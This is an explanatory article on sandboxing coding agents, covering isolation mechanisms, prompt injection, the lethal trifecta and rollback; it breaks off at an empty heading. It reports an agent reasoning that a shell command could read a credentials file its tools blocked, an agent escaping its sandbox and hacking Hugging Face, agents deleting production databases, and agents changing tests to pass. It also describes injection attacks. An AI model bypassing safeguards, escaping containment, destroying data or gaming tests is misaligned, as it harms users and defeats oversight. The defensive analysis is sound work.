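# Sandboxed execution for coding agents: running commands safely and keeping checkable records of web browsing

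## Why coding agents are run in a sandbox

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it edit files, run commands and browse the web. Developers use coding agents to fix bugs, write tests and add features, often without watching each step. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks, credentials and computing resources the agent can use.

Sandboxing is older than language models. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a definition from 2000 whose example is the Java applet, a small program that a web page loaded into the visitor's browser. Another definition in the entry describes an environment that keeps suspect software "from accessing any system resources except those for which the software is authorized". An applet was written by a stranger but was finished before it ran, whereas a coding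 agent's model writes much of its code during the run, partly in response to text it comes across, so nobody can inspect that code beforehand.

### The cycle of model, action and observation

A language model only produces text. The program around it, the harness, carries out any tool requests in that text. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) adopt software developer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and write the loop out as an algorithm. The harness starts with a list of messages containing its standing instructions and the user's request. It sends the list to the model and adds the model's reply to it. If the reply contains a tool request, the harness runs the named tool with the given arguments and adds the result too. It then sends the longer list back to the model. The loop stops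 when the model signals that the task is complete or when it reaches a fixed limit on steps.

Pirch and colleagues wrote about general-purpose assistants, but coding agents work the same way. In OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents, the request is called an action and the result an observation. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes three main kinds of action the model can take: shell commands, Python code, and web browser instructions such as a click or a page address. Observations include command output, web page text and screenshots. OpenHands records the actions, observations and user's messages in chronological order, and the model works from this record at its next step.

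Web pages and error messages from tests therefore end up in the same list as the user's request, which causes much of the trouble with coding agents.

A shell is a program that takes typed commands and passes them to the operating system. A command run from a shell normally has the identity of the person who opened the shell, and the operating system grants or refuses access based on that identity. An agent with a shell can therefore read, change or delete nearly everything its user can. The main exceptions are actions that need further proof of identity, such as an administrator's password. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the company team that tests AI systems by attacking them, lists what a developer's machine tends to hold: keys to other servers, credentials for cloud accounts, and files of access tokens in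 the project directory.

The NVIDIA team concludes that the operating system has to enforce the limits on an agent, because limits set there cover every process, however it started. The team considers it insufficient for the harness to check each command before it runs, since once a command starts another program, the harness neither sees nor controls what that program does. For example, a command that runs a test suite is short and looks harmless, but it executes whatever the test files contain, including lines the agent wrote a minute earlier.

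### Kernel, host, container and virtual machine

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls every program's access to files, memory and devices. To open a file or send data over the network, a program has to make a system call to the kernel. Pirch and colleagues give the example of `read`, the call used for almost any attempt to read stored data on most Unix-like systems. The kernel is therefore a natural place to limit what a program can do, and a flaw in it is serious for the same reason.

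The host is the machine on which the sandbox runs. It may be the developer's laptop or a server in a data centre.

A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files and the network but shares the host's kernel. To a program inside, it looks like a separate computer with its own directories and installed software. Docker, the company behind the best-known container software, says in its introduction *Use containers to Build, Share and Run your applications* that a container's packaged files usually take up tens of megabytes.

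A virtual machine imitates a computer's hardware and runs a full operating system on it, with its own kernel. Docker says virtual machines typically take up tens of gigabytes and can be slow to start, though stripped-down versions called microVMs are smaller and start faster. Code that attacks a virtual machine's kernel still has to get out of the virtual machine to reach the host's kernel, whereas code in a container already uses the host's kernel directly.

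### A running example

Suppose a developer has a Python project on a laptop, and one of its tests fails because the code cannot read a certain file format. The developer asks a coding agent to make the test pass. Nothing installed can read the format, so the agent has to install a package and read the documentation on the package's website to use it correctly.

The workspace, the directory the agent is given to work on, holds the source code, the tests and a `.env` file with an access token for a cloud service. The developer's keys, other projects and private files are elsewhere on the laptop. The run might take a dozen turns of the cycle. The agent runs the test and receives an error message, installs the package and receives the installer's output, then opens the documentation and receives a page of text. It edits a source file, runs the test again and reports to the developer that it passes.

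A coding agent can cause harm by making a mistake, following an instruction that someone planted in the material it reads, running a malicious package, or deliberately looking for a way around a restriction that blocks its goal. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on a microVM sandbox for Macs, treats the agent as an adversary with full control inside the sandbox, whatever the cause. That is a sound rule for designing a boundary, but the causes still deserve separate treatment because they do damage in different places and some of them pass through boundaries that stop the others.

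### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool result that the model treats as an instruction although the user did not give it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) says he coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which a program inserts a visitor's input into a database command and the database executes that input. Language models have a similar weakness because everything they receive becomes one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text they process, and they cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Willison distinguishes prompt injection, whose victim is the user, from jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to do something its maker forbids.

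In the running example, the documentation page is the obvious carrier. NVIDIA's team names others that a coding agent encounters in ordinary work, including repositories, proposed code changes, change history, and files that hold a project's standing instructions for agents.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such attacks work through a public competition. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the coding scenarios, where attackers planted text in places such as code comments and configuration files, 2.51% of attempts succeeded.

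Attackers in the competition could read the whole conversation up to the point of injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know that much, and Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The models date from 2025, and most ran with extended reasoning switched off. But even a rare failure can happen fairly soon when an agent reads thousands of outside texts a day.

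### The host and the data inside

Prasakis draws two boundaries around a sandbox. The boundary with the host protects the developer's machine, and the boundary with the network protects the data inside the sandbox and other people's systems.

The best-documented risk to the host is plain error by the agent. Once the agent in the example has fixed the test, it might try to delete its temporary directories, and this kind of clean-up can go wrong. In December 2025, Willison (2025) recorded a case in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, issued a clean-up command that named three project directories and, by accident, the user's entire home directory. The command deleted most of what was on the user's Mac. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a similar case from the month before. Claude Code had mistakenly created a directory named `~`, which is also the shell's abbreviation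 for the home directory. When it tried to delete that directory without quoting the name, the shell read the tilde as the abbreviation. Docker makes a sandbox for coding agents and so has a commercial interest in such stories, but the mechanism is ordinary, and people have also lost files because of a misread tilde.

An instruction planted in the documentation page could also target the host by getting the agent to add a line to the shell's start-up file. The attacker's command would then run each time the developer opened a terminal, long after the agent had finished. A malicious package can make the same change directly, since installing a package often runs code included in it. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* notes that installation and test commands amount to running arbitrary commands when an attacker controls their input. An agent might also loosen the permissions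 on a system directory after an installation fails for lack of permission. If the sandbox is properly isolated from the host, all of these changes are made in a file system that the developer can discard.

Data inside the sandbox is harder to protect because the agent needs some of it. The agent has to read source code to repair it. The failing test may not need the token in the `.env` file, but the token enters the sandbox with the rest of the workspace. While looking for the cause of an error, the agent might print all its settings, including the token, to a log that others can see. A malicious package could also read the file during installation and send its contents elsewhere.

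Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, summarises a November 2025 demonstration similar to the running example, in which the security firm PromptArmor tested Antigravity, Google's programming environment with a built-in agent. The agent read a web page that posed as a guide to connecting two pieces of software and contained hidden instructions to collect code and credentials from the workspace. Antigravity's own file-reading tools blocked access to the `.env` file because the project had marked it as one to leave out of version control. In its reasoning trace, the agent noted that this restriction applied to those tools, so a shell command might still read the file. Isolating the agent from the laptop would not have protected the file, because the file would have been inside the sandbox with the agent. Protecting data inside the sandbox depends on limiting what the agent can open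 there and what can leave over the network.

### Outside parties and the result of the run

A run can harm people who know nothing about it. In the example, if the token in the `.env` file belongs to the live service instead of a test account, a careless test run could send messages to real customers. The mistake would be the model's or the developer's. A planted instruction or a malicious package could also cause the sandbox to attack other machines over its network connection, and the traffic would appear to come from the developer. Prasakis includes attacks launched from a sandbox in the threat model, and cites a case in which an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox through a chain of vulnerabilities and inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

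An attack on a coding agent can also harm people who have never run one. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports on research into Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex as they ran in their makers' own public repositories. The researchers showed that an injected instruction could let an attacker steal credentials and then tamper with software that other people install.

Prasakis's two boundaries do little to protect the integrity of a run's result, which consists of the changed code, the test outcome and the agent's report. The developer relies on all three. A model that misreads the documentation may change a test's expected value to match the code's wrong output. An agent told not to touch the tests may write code that recognises the test's input and returns the right answer for that input alone. A malicious package could alter the test program so that it always reports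 success. In one of the competition's coding scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues had attackers try to make an agent insert a backdoor, a hidden way into the program, when it was asked to fix a bug. An attack succeeded only if the agent's final message concealed the manipulation, and most users read little besides that message. The log of actions is usually available, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

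A sandbox partly helps here by letting the developer start from a known state and afterwards run the original tests on the changed code in a fresh environment that the agent never touched. This would expose an altered test or a doctored test program, but not a backdoor that no test looks for. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version of OpenHands ran all tool calls in containers "for safety and reproducibility". Of these two reasons, reproducibility is the one that matters for checking the result.

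### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls the combination that makes data theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The theft fails if any one of these is missing, because an attacker needs the untrusted content to give the agent instructions, the access to obtain the data, and the outside channel to receive it.

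The running example combines private data, untrusted content and an outward channel. The source code and the token are private. The documentation page, the package's files and its installer's output are untrusted. Any web request, from the shell or the browser, is an outward channel, because the page address can itself carry data to the server. The set-up is ordinary and reasonable, because the task requires a package and its documentation, and these alone bring in the untrusted text and the network connection.

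In August 2025, the independent researcher Johann Rehberger showed that OpenHands was vulnerable to this pattern (Willison, *The Summer of Johann*, 2025).

Willison argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the parts. He considers filters that catch 95% of attacks inadequate because an attacker can keep rephrasing until one gets through. In the example, the agent cannot do its task without untrusted content, since it needs the documentation and the new package. The token can be removed, but the source code cannot, so the agent still has private data unless the code is already public. The remaining option is to restrict the outward channel by letting the agent reach only a few destinations. Willison also considers this channel the easiest part to restrict in general.

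Anthropic has disputed the premise that filtering must fail. In August 2026 it published an evaluation it had commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its newer models running in Claude Code's auto mode, where automated checks approve many actions in place of the user. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of about 0.4% would still produce no successes one time in twenty, so the result is excellent but does not prove immunity. It also covers only attacks like those tested. Willison welcomed the figures, asked for more independent confirmation, and described an attack that he did not see how auto mode could stop. In this attack, a package's instructions tell the agent to run another program before the tests, supposedly to fetch needed files. An agent fixing a failing test would have every reason to comply,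 but the program steals data.

The trifecta describes only data theft. An agent can delete the home directory without an outward channel, and it can plant a backdoor without an outward channel or access to private data. An agent with one part of the trifecta removed can still do both.

### OpenHands' own account of the risk

In the same month as Rehberger's finding, Robert Brennan (2025) set out the OpenHands team's view in *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents*. The team holds that access to `curl`, a common command for fetching web addresses, is enough by itself to expose an agent to injected text and let it send data out. Brennan tested the first of these risks on OpenHands with the model Claude Sonnet 4. The agent visited a page whose text told it to download a script and run it at once, but it declined and described the request as a security risk. When Brennan repeated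 the test with a less suspicious address, the agent began examining the script but still did not run it. Brennan calls this protection "a soft block, not a hard one". It depends on how the model responds, which varies between attempts and between models.

Brennan then compares the danger with risks that developers already accept. They pipe installation scripts from the internet straight into a shell. They also copy a stranger's project and run `npm install`, which downloads the JavaScript packages the project needs and their dependencies. Either habit gives an attacker free access to the developer's files. Usually nothing happens, but attackers did compromise the official installation script of Codecov, a tool for measuring test coverage, and an attack in a package several steps down the dependency chain of VueJS, a popular framework, affected its users. Brennan calls agent security a set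 of old problems in a new form and gives the usual advice to stick to trusted sources. At that time, the team knew of demonstrated attacks on OpenHands but no real ones.

The comparison works well for the package in the running example, because a malicious package does the same damage whether a person or an agent installs it, and existing defences still apply. It works less well for the documentation page, because reading a hostile page doesn't harm a developer, while an agent may act on what it reads. Brennan answers that the user controls the top-level instructions and can name a specific, trusted page. That works when the user knows in advance which pages the task requires, but users often don't, and this is part of the appeal of a coding agent.

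Brennan writes that if an agent in a container runs a command to delete everything, it wrecks its own environment and not the laptop. But Brennan also says that "sandboxing only gets us so far", because the environment contains the source code and may also hold secrets.

When Brennan wrote, every OpenHands conversation took place in a container. The redesign that Wang and colleagues presented later in 2025 made this optional, and by default the agent now runs directly on the user's machine. They made the change because the agent and sandbox could crash separately and leave a corrupted session, and because many tools expect direct access to local files and credentials. Users now decide whether to use a sandbox, and they often decide against it or never consider it. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 26 of 68 people who used coding agents (38.2%) ran them in a sandbox and 35 (51.5%) never had.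 Most of those who did not use one said they had not considered it. The respondents came from Prasakis's professional circles and university, so the percentages do not generalise, though a third of the sample worked in security and might have been expected to use sandboxes more than most people.

### What isolation cannot do

Isolation does not affect whether the code is correct. If the agent in the example misunderstands the file format, running it in a container will not fix the mistake. NVIDIA's guidance on sandboxing does not cover wrong or manipulated output, which it leaves to the user.

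Isolation also does not prevent an agent from doing harm with the resources it is allowed to use. For example, if a sandbox gives the agent the developer's actual project directory instead of a copy, the agent can damage or delete anything in it. Prasakis lists this as an accepted risk of SideKernel. Version control can restore committed files, but not uncommitted work or an untracked `.env` file.

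Losses can be larger when an agent has access to remote services. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that in 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the production database and its backups with a single request to the company's cloud provider. A 30-hour outage followed. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* also reports that Claude Code deleted the production database of the course platform DataTalks.Club while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. The hosting company restored the data within a day. A container would not have prevented either deletion as long as the agent could reach the provider with a working credential, because the provider would still have received a valid request.

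The code eventually leaves the sandbox too. Once the developer accepts the fix and runs the program on the laptop or a server, it runs with the permissions available there, and a backdoor that did no damage inside the container becomes active.

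## Choosing an isolation mechanism

Isolation mechanisms differ mainly in how much of the host an agent's code can reach. The least isolated agent runs as an ordinary program with the developer's own permissions, and the most isolated runs on a different machine. The options in between are operating-system restrictions on a process, containers, containers with an extra kernel in front of the host's, and microVMs. Stronger separation tends to mean slower start-up, higher memory use, less compatibility or more set-up work, though the differences in speed are often small compared with the time a model takes to reply.

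### No isolation

Without a sandbox, an agent is limited only by its user's permissions and any approvals the harness requires, so an attacker can do damage without exploiting a software flaw. The advantages are that every tool on the machine works, no setup is needed, and commands start without added delay.

Some makers of coding agents choose this deliberately. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agents. It reports that the developers of one of them, Pi, argue in its documentation that a partial sandbox inside the agent's own process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Aider, another open-source agent, relies on its user to pick the files it may edit and to review each change (Rombaut, *Inside the Scaffold*, 2026), which works only while the user is watching.

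### Operating-system restrictions

A kernel can deny one process access that it grants to the user's other programs. On macOS, a harness can use Seatbelt for this by starting a command with a profile of allowed and denied operations. On Linux, Landlock lets a process without administrator rights restrict itself to certain directories and network ports, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. Bubblewrap, a Linux program, starts a command inside namespaces, which give a process its own view of files, users or the network.

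Barbaste and colleagues describe how OpenAI's Codex uses bubblewrap on Linux to make the whole file system read-only except for chosen directories, and to cut the process off from the network. This stops an agent from deleting the home directory. Unless further rules hide the developer's keys, the process can still read them, and only the lack of a network connection stops it from sending them elsewhere.

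The host's kernel enforces all these rules, so a kernel flaw that the agent can trigger through a permitted system call would let it bypass them. A rule that permits too much has the same effect, even if the kernel has no flaw. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox built on Landlock and seccomp. Its threat model, the list of attacks the sandbox has to withstand, explicitly excludes kernel vulnerabilities. The paper recommends a microVM instead for machines shared by mutually hostile users.

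Restrictions of this kind add very little overhead. On an ordinary six-core workstation, Wang and Zheng timed a command that prints one line of text. It took about 6 milliseconds under Sandlock, which accounted for about 5 of them, and about a quarter of a second in Docker, roughly 44 times as long. The database Redis ran as fast under Sandlock as without it, but reached only about 76% of its normal throughput in Docker. Sandlock slows some network traffic when the rules name particular hosts, because a supervising program then checks each message. With these checks, a short exchange between two local programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20, a trivial delay compared with the time a model call takes.

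Wang and Zheng ran Python, Node.js, `make` and the test runner `pytest` unmodified in Sandlock after granting them access to their temporary directories, but have not yet tested a wide range of tools. Sandlock does not start on Linux versions older than 6.12. Its memory limit counts the address space that a program requests, which is adequate against a runaway test but weaker than the kernel's accounting against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust memory.

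### Containers

Container software combines namespaces with control groups, which cap a process's use of memory and processor time, and usually adds a seccomp filter. A program called a runtime, most often `runc`, sets these up, and the host's kernel enforces them. An attacker can therefore look for a flaw in either the runtime or the kernel.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, counted about 3,500 published Linux kernel vulnerabilities over 24 months. Code in a container can try any of them that an ordinary program can trigger. They also found that 13 of the 16 vulnerabilities ever published for `runc` were container escapes, including three that its maintainers disclosed on the same day in November 2025. An earlier escape, Leaky Vessels, came from a small mistake. `runc` left open a reference to a host directory, and a specially made container could follow it to the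 host's files (Rashidi, 2026, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*).

A quarter-second startup delay matters little for a container that lasts through a whole task, but the delays add up when the harness starts a new container for every command. Most Linux programs run unchanged in a container, so the main work is preparing the image, the packaged files the container starts from, with the right language versions and tools. On a Mac, Docker Desktop and similar products run a virtual machine to supply the Linux kernel that a Linux container needs. Code that escapes from the container first reaches that virtual machine and any Mac directories the developer has shared with it.

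### Containers with an intermediate kernel

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, called Sentry, between the container and the host. Sentry is an ordinary program that intercepts the container's system calls and answers most of them itself. Andronchik and Lokhmakov count 84 host system calls that Sentry is allowed to use, compared with more than 400 for code in a plain container. An attacker would generally have to take control of Sentry and then find a way to the host through those 84 calls. The only published gVisor escape they list dates from 2018, when a gap in the system call filter let contained code rename files on the host.

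gVisor's main drawbacks are lower compatibility and slower file access. According to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025), it supports fewer programs than Docker because it does not implement every system call. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents running in a healthcare setting, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20 to 40% overhead to sequential file reads. Neither delay mattered much there, since the agents spent 500 to 3,000 milliseconds waiting for each model reply. A coding agent that compiles a large project reads far more files, so the slower reads would delay it noticeably. Wang and Zheng give gVisor's start-up time as about 200 milliseconds, but this is a rough figure for comparison that they did not measure themselves.

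### MicroVMs

In a microVM, the agent's code runs on its own kernel. The processor's virtualisation hardware separates the virtual machine's memory from the host's, and a program called a virtual machine monitor emulates the few devices the machine needs, such as a disk and a network card. Firecracker, the monitor Amazon uses for its Lambda and Fargate cloud services, is allowed to make only 55 different system calls to the host. It used 13 of them in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, whether the code inside printed a line of text or loaded a data-analysis library.

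An attacker who takes over the kernel inside a microVM still has to break the monitor, and published flaws show that this is possible. In 2026, Firecracker's maintainers disclosed one flaw that let code in the virtual machine write outside the memory set aside for a virtual device, and another that could overwrite files on the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published exploit that used either flaw to take full control of the host. Cloud Hypervisor, a similar monitor, had a flaw in its virtual disk the same year that an attacker could escalate to a complete escape, according to its advisory.

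*Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system that gives every agent job its own Firecracker microVM, cites boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Docker took about as long in Wang and Zheng's test, so start-up time is no longer a strong argument for containers. Memory use may be a stronger one, because each microVM needs room for its own kernel and system services. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) allotted 8 gigabytes to the machine in their experiments, though this was a limit and the machine may have used less. The host also needs working hardware virtualisation, which some rented cloud machines do not offer. A Linux microVM on a Mac cannot build or test native Mac applications, as Prasakis points out, so their developers may have to use Seatbelt.

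### Remote machines

An agent running on a remote machine can reach nothing on the developer's laptop except what the developer has copied across or unlocked with a credential. The remote machine's operator still has to isolate its customers from one another, usually with one of the mechanisms above. E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, uses Firecracker, so a flaw in Firecracker would endanger E2B and its other customers before it endangered the developer's laptop.

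The developer gives up some control in exchange. Source code has to go to the provider's machine, every command crosses the network, and the machine costs money. The developer also depends on the provider to install security fixes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov classed E2B's hosted service as "opaque" because outsiders cannot see which version of Firecracker it runs. Using a second local computer avoids some of these problems. Of the 26 sandbox users in Prasakis's survey, two kept a separate machine for AI.

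### Configuration, threat model and implementation

The order above applies to designs, and products with the same design can differ a great deal. Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed five sandboxes, each with its default settings, on the same kind of Linux server. They checked which of 14 kernel features used in past exploits were reachable from inside each sandbox, and how up to date its isolation software was in May 2026.

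| Product | Mechanism | Exploited features reachable, of 14 | Isolation software |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Intermediate kernel | 5 | Current |
| E2B, self-hosted | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 7 | Same version for 399 days |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 11 | Current |
| Daytona | Container | 11 | Current |
| Arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 12 | Same version for at least 471 days |

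One microVM product thus left more of these features open than the container did. The counts are not a measure of risk to the host, because the kernel that responds in a microVM is usually the virtual machine's own, and an attacker who exploits it must still escape the virtual machine to reach the host. But they do show that the features left open depend heavily on settings. Arrakis, for instance, let code inside the sandbox use the host's virtualisation interface, which few coding tasks require.

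More worryingly, the version column shows that Arrakis still installed a version of Cloud Hypervisor from before the fixes for two serious vulnerabilities. Self-hosted E2B had gone at least 44 days without the fix for Firecracker's memory flaw. Daytona, which uses a plain container, had every recent `runc` fix. Libkrun's lack of published flaws is not reassuring either, because it had no public programme of automated bug-hunting, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov think the most likely explanation is that nobody had looked. They decline to give an overall ranking, and their results apply to an operator running untrusted code on its own server, not to a service where strangers share a server.

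Prasakis accepts that containers isolate less strongly than microVMs but does not extend this to Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox. A program running under Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, which is a weakness, but the kernel itself enforces a specific policy on what the program may do. Whether Seatbelt or a microVM is safer depends on the threat model, and Prasakis leaves the comparison to a future study. For example, a Seatbelt profile that blocks the network and hides everything outside the workspace protects better against key theft than a microVM with the home directory shared and the internet open, but the microVM protects better against a kernel exploit.

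There is little direct evidence on such questions. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents' execution environments and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark.

### What coding tools used in 2026

The eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined, in versions from July 2026, had no common approach. The table covers nine of them.

| Agent | Isolation in the version studied |
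|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | Built-in sandbox: bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, restricted processes on Windows |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Built-in sandbox for several operating systems, with configurable policies |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Operating-system sandbox that the user has to switch on |
| Hermes (Nous Research) | No operating-system sandbox of its own; the user can choose among six places to run commands, including containers |
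| Mistral Vibe, OpenCode | Permission rules only |
| Pi | None built in; available through extensions |
| Aider, mini-SWE-agent | None |

Project size does not explain the differences. Hermes is among the largest of the eleven, but its developers focused on scanning text for injected instructions instead of a built-in sandbox. A built-in sandbox takes a lot of work to write and maintain, and the existing ones have many thousands of lines of code.

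Rombaut examined slightly earlier versions of 13 open-source agents, and the two studies differ on some points. Rombaut lists Gemini CLI as having no isolation. Rombaut also describes Landlock as a regular part of Codex's Linux sandbox, whereas Barbaste and colleagues found it only as a fallback for older set-ups. These products change within months, so anyone relying on a particular default should check it in the installed version.

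Of the five agents in Rombaut's list that ran commands in Docker, most came from benchmark research, where every run needs an identical starting point. Agents for everyday terminal use mostly ran directly on the developer's machine, alongside the files and tools they were meant to work with. OpenHands was one of the five, but its current version lets the user choose where commands run.

### Why developers go without a sandbox

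Prasakis's informal survey suggests that inconvenience puts developers off sandboxes more than slowness does. Of its 80 respondents, 68 used agents, and fewer than 40% of those ran a sandbox. Prasakis expects the true share to be lower because the sample leaned towards people who know about security.

Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight complained of having to set up their tools, logins and settings from scratch, and eight had trouble with ports and networking. Seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Only four said the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties, but six of the seven who had stopped using sandboxes said the security was not worth the effort.

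Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, eleven knew of no good option and seven thought their agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient (respondents could give several reasons). Some of those seven may well have been using a sandbox without counting it as one, so the survey probably understates protection in this respect, even if its sample overstates it in another.

Prasakis designed SideKernel to address the three most common complaints. It starts a small Linux virtual machine on a Mac with the developer's current directory already shared, makes network ports available on the Mac as programs open them, and can keep installed packages for the next session. Prasakis compared it with four other microVM sandboxes for Macs on 23 practical tests, such as whether a developer can paste an image from the clipboard into the agent's session. A sandbox passed a test if it had a built-in feature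 for the job. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for coding agents, each passed 19, and Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12.

SideKernel's high score is unsurprising, since the same person built it, chose the tests and ran them. The tests give equal weight to trivial and important features and do not measure security. SideKernel has had no formal security review. The comparison is more useful as a list of features to try before adopting a sandbox, because developers tend to switch off a sandbox they find tiresome.

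### Snapshots and rollback

A snapshot, or checkpoint, is a saved state of the sandbox, and a rollback returns the sandbox to that state. If the agent in the running example installs a package that breaks the project, a rollback undoes the installation. Deleting the message about the package from the model's history would leave it installed.

A sandbox's state includes both its files and the memory of its running programs, and the two have to match. Dong and colleagues explain that restoring only the files to an earlier state leaves a running program with contents in memory that are no longer on the disk, while restoring only the program makes it resume among files that have since changed. Resetting a project with Git causes the first problem, and it also misses installed packages and anything else outside the repository. Some agents instead return to the original state and repeat every command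 up to the desired point, which takes longer as the run progresses.

Virtual machine snapshots save everything together but copy a lot of unchanged data. In the runs that Dong and colleagues analysed, each step changed on average 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. Their system, DeltaBox, therefore saves only the changes. For files, it freezes the layer the agent has been writing to and places an empty one on top. The agent's next changes go into the new layer, and a rollback switches back to the earlier set of layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process from which it can quickly start another, and writes a fuller copy to disk in the background. During a rollback, it switches the files before resuming the process, so the process never runs with the wrong files.

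Dong and colleagues tested this by replaying coding tasks in which an agent explored several possible fixes and repeatedly backed out of them.

| System | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| E2B, self-hosted | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| Copying files and repeating commands | 313.2 ms | 14,221 ms |

DeltaBox saves while the model is composing its next reply, so the agent does not have to wait. If the frozen process is no longer in memory, restoring it from disk takes 9.29 milliseconds. In complete runs, saving and restoring took 41.5% of the total time on E2B, 46.3% on CubeSandbox, and 1 to 2% on DeltaBox. DeltaBox's developers made these measurements on a 96-core server, and the E2B figures do not describe its hosted service. The gap matters most for this kind of search, which averaged about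 26 saves and 28 restores per task, whereas a developer who rolls back twice in an afternoon would hardly notice a one-second snapshot.

DeltaBox runs alternative attempts at one task inside a single virtual machine, so they are less isolated from one another than attempts run in separate machines. Rollback also only undoes changes inside the sandbox, so it cannot recall a message the agent has sent or restore a remote database the agent has deleted. Sandlock has the same limit because it can hold back file changes until the developer accepts or discards them, but not network requests. Wang and Zheng suggest a future extension that would hold outgoing requests in the same way.

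### Three worked choices

For a trusted personal project, operating-system restrictions are usually enough. In the running example, the developer wrote the code, and the likeliest accident is a careless delete command. A sandbox that can write only to the workspace and temporary directories limits the damage to those places, adds a few milliseconds and leaves the installed tools usable. The developer should commit or copy the work first, because the sandbox does not protect the workspace from the agent. The new package might contain a kernel exploit, but it could steal a readable key far more easily, so restricting readable files and network destinations matters more here than isolating the kernel. Codex and Gemini CLI have a suitable sandbox built in, and in Claude Code the developer has to enable one.

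An unknown repository needs a disposable microVM or a remote machine, because a stranger may have written its files to attack whoever opens them. The agent's harness should run inside that environment too. Rashidi describes two flaws in Claude Code, both since fixed, that took effect before the user had confirmed that they trusted a project. One could let the project's code run, and the other could leak the user's Anthropic API key. A sandbox that confines only the agent's commands might not have stopped either. At the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules required attacks to come through content encountered in ordinary use, such as a web page or repository.

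The developer should therefore clone the repository inside the virtual machine, share no directories from the host, and supply only a model credential with a low spending limit. If the agent produces a useful change, the developer can copy it out as text for review and then delete the machine. A plain container would be a reasonable fallback on a fully patched host with nothing valuable on it.

For thousands of parallel evaluation runs, a rough calculation suggests that memory is a greater constraint than start-up time. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 ten-minute runs and carries out 500 at a time. Each of the 500 slots handles 20 runs in sequence, which takes 200 minutes. If each sandbox takes a quarter of a second to start, this adds five seconds to the total. Running 500 virtual machines with 8 gigabytes of memory each would need 4 terabytes if they all used their full allotment.

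The laboratory can therefore choose an isolation mechanism mainly by threat and memory use. Containers on dedicated servers suit ordinary bug-fixing tasks, while gVisor or microVMs suit tests of models that might try to escape, as the OpenAI agent that reached Hugging Face did. Each run needs a fresh sandbox from the same image so that nothing left over from one run can affect the next run's score. Dong and colleagues report that a much larger system, DSec, on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains agents, hosts more than 380,000 sandboxes at once and builds their file systems from shared layers.

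Fast copying from a prepared snapshot becomes worth its extra complexity when the runs also train the model, because expensive processors may otherwise stand idle while the sandboxes start. Dong and colleagues estimated that, with 16 or 64 parallel runs, the processors would be working for 95 to 97% of each training step with DeltaBox, 66 to 67% with self-hosted E2B and 47 to 57% with CubeSandbox.

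## How OpenHands runs a command

The original 2024 design of OpenHands, which its developers call V0, ran every command in a Docker container. V1, a redesign that made the container optional, began to replace V0 in late 2025. The developers described V1 in a November 2025 paper that was later accepted at MLSys 2026, a conference on machine learning systems.

In the running example, the agent first runs the failing test with a command such as `pytest tests/test_reader.py`. The model receives the same error message in either design. The designs differ in which parts of OpenHands share an environment with the test while it runs. In V1, those parts include the model's API key and the log of the run.

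### The original design

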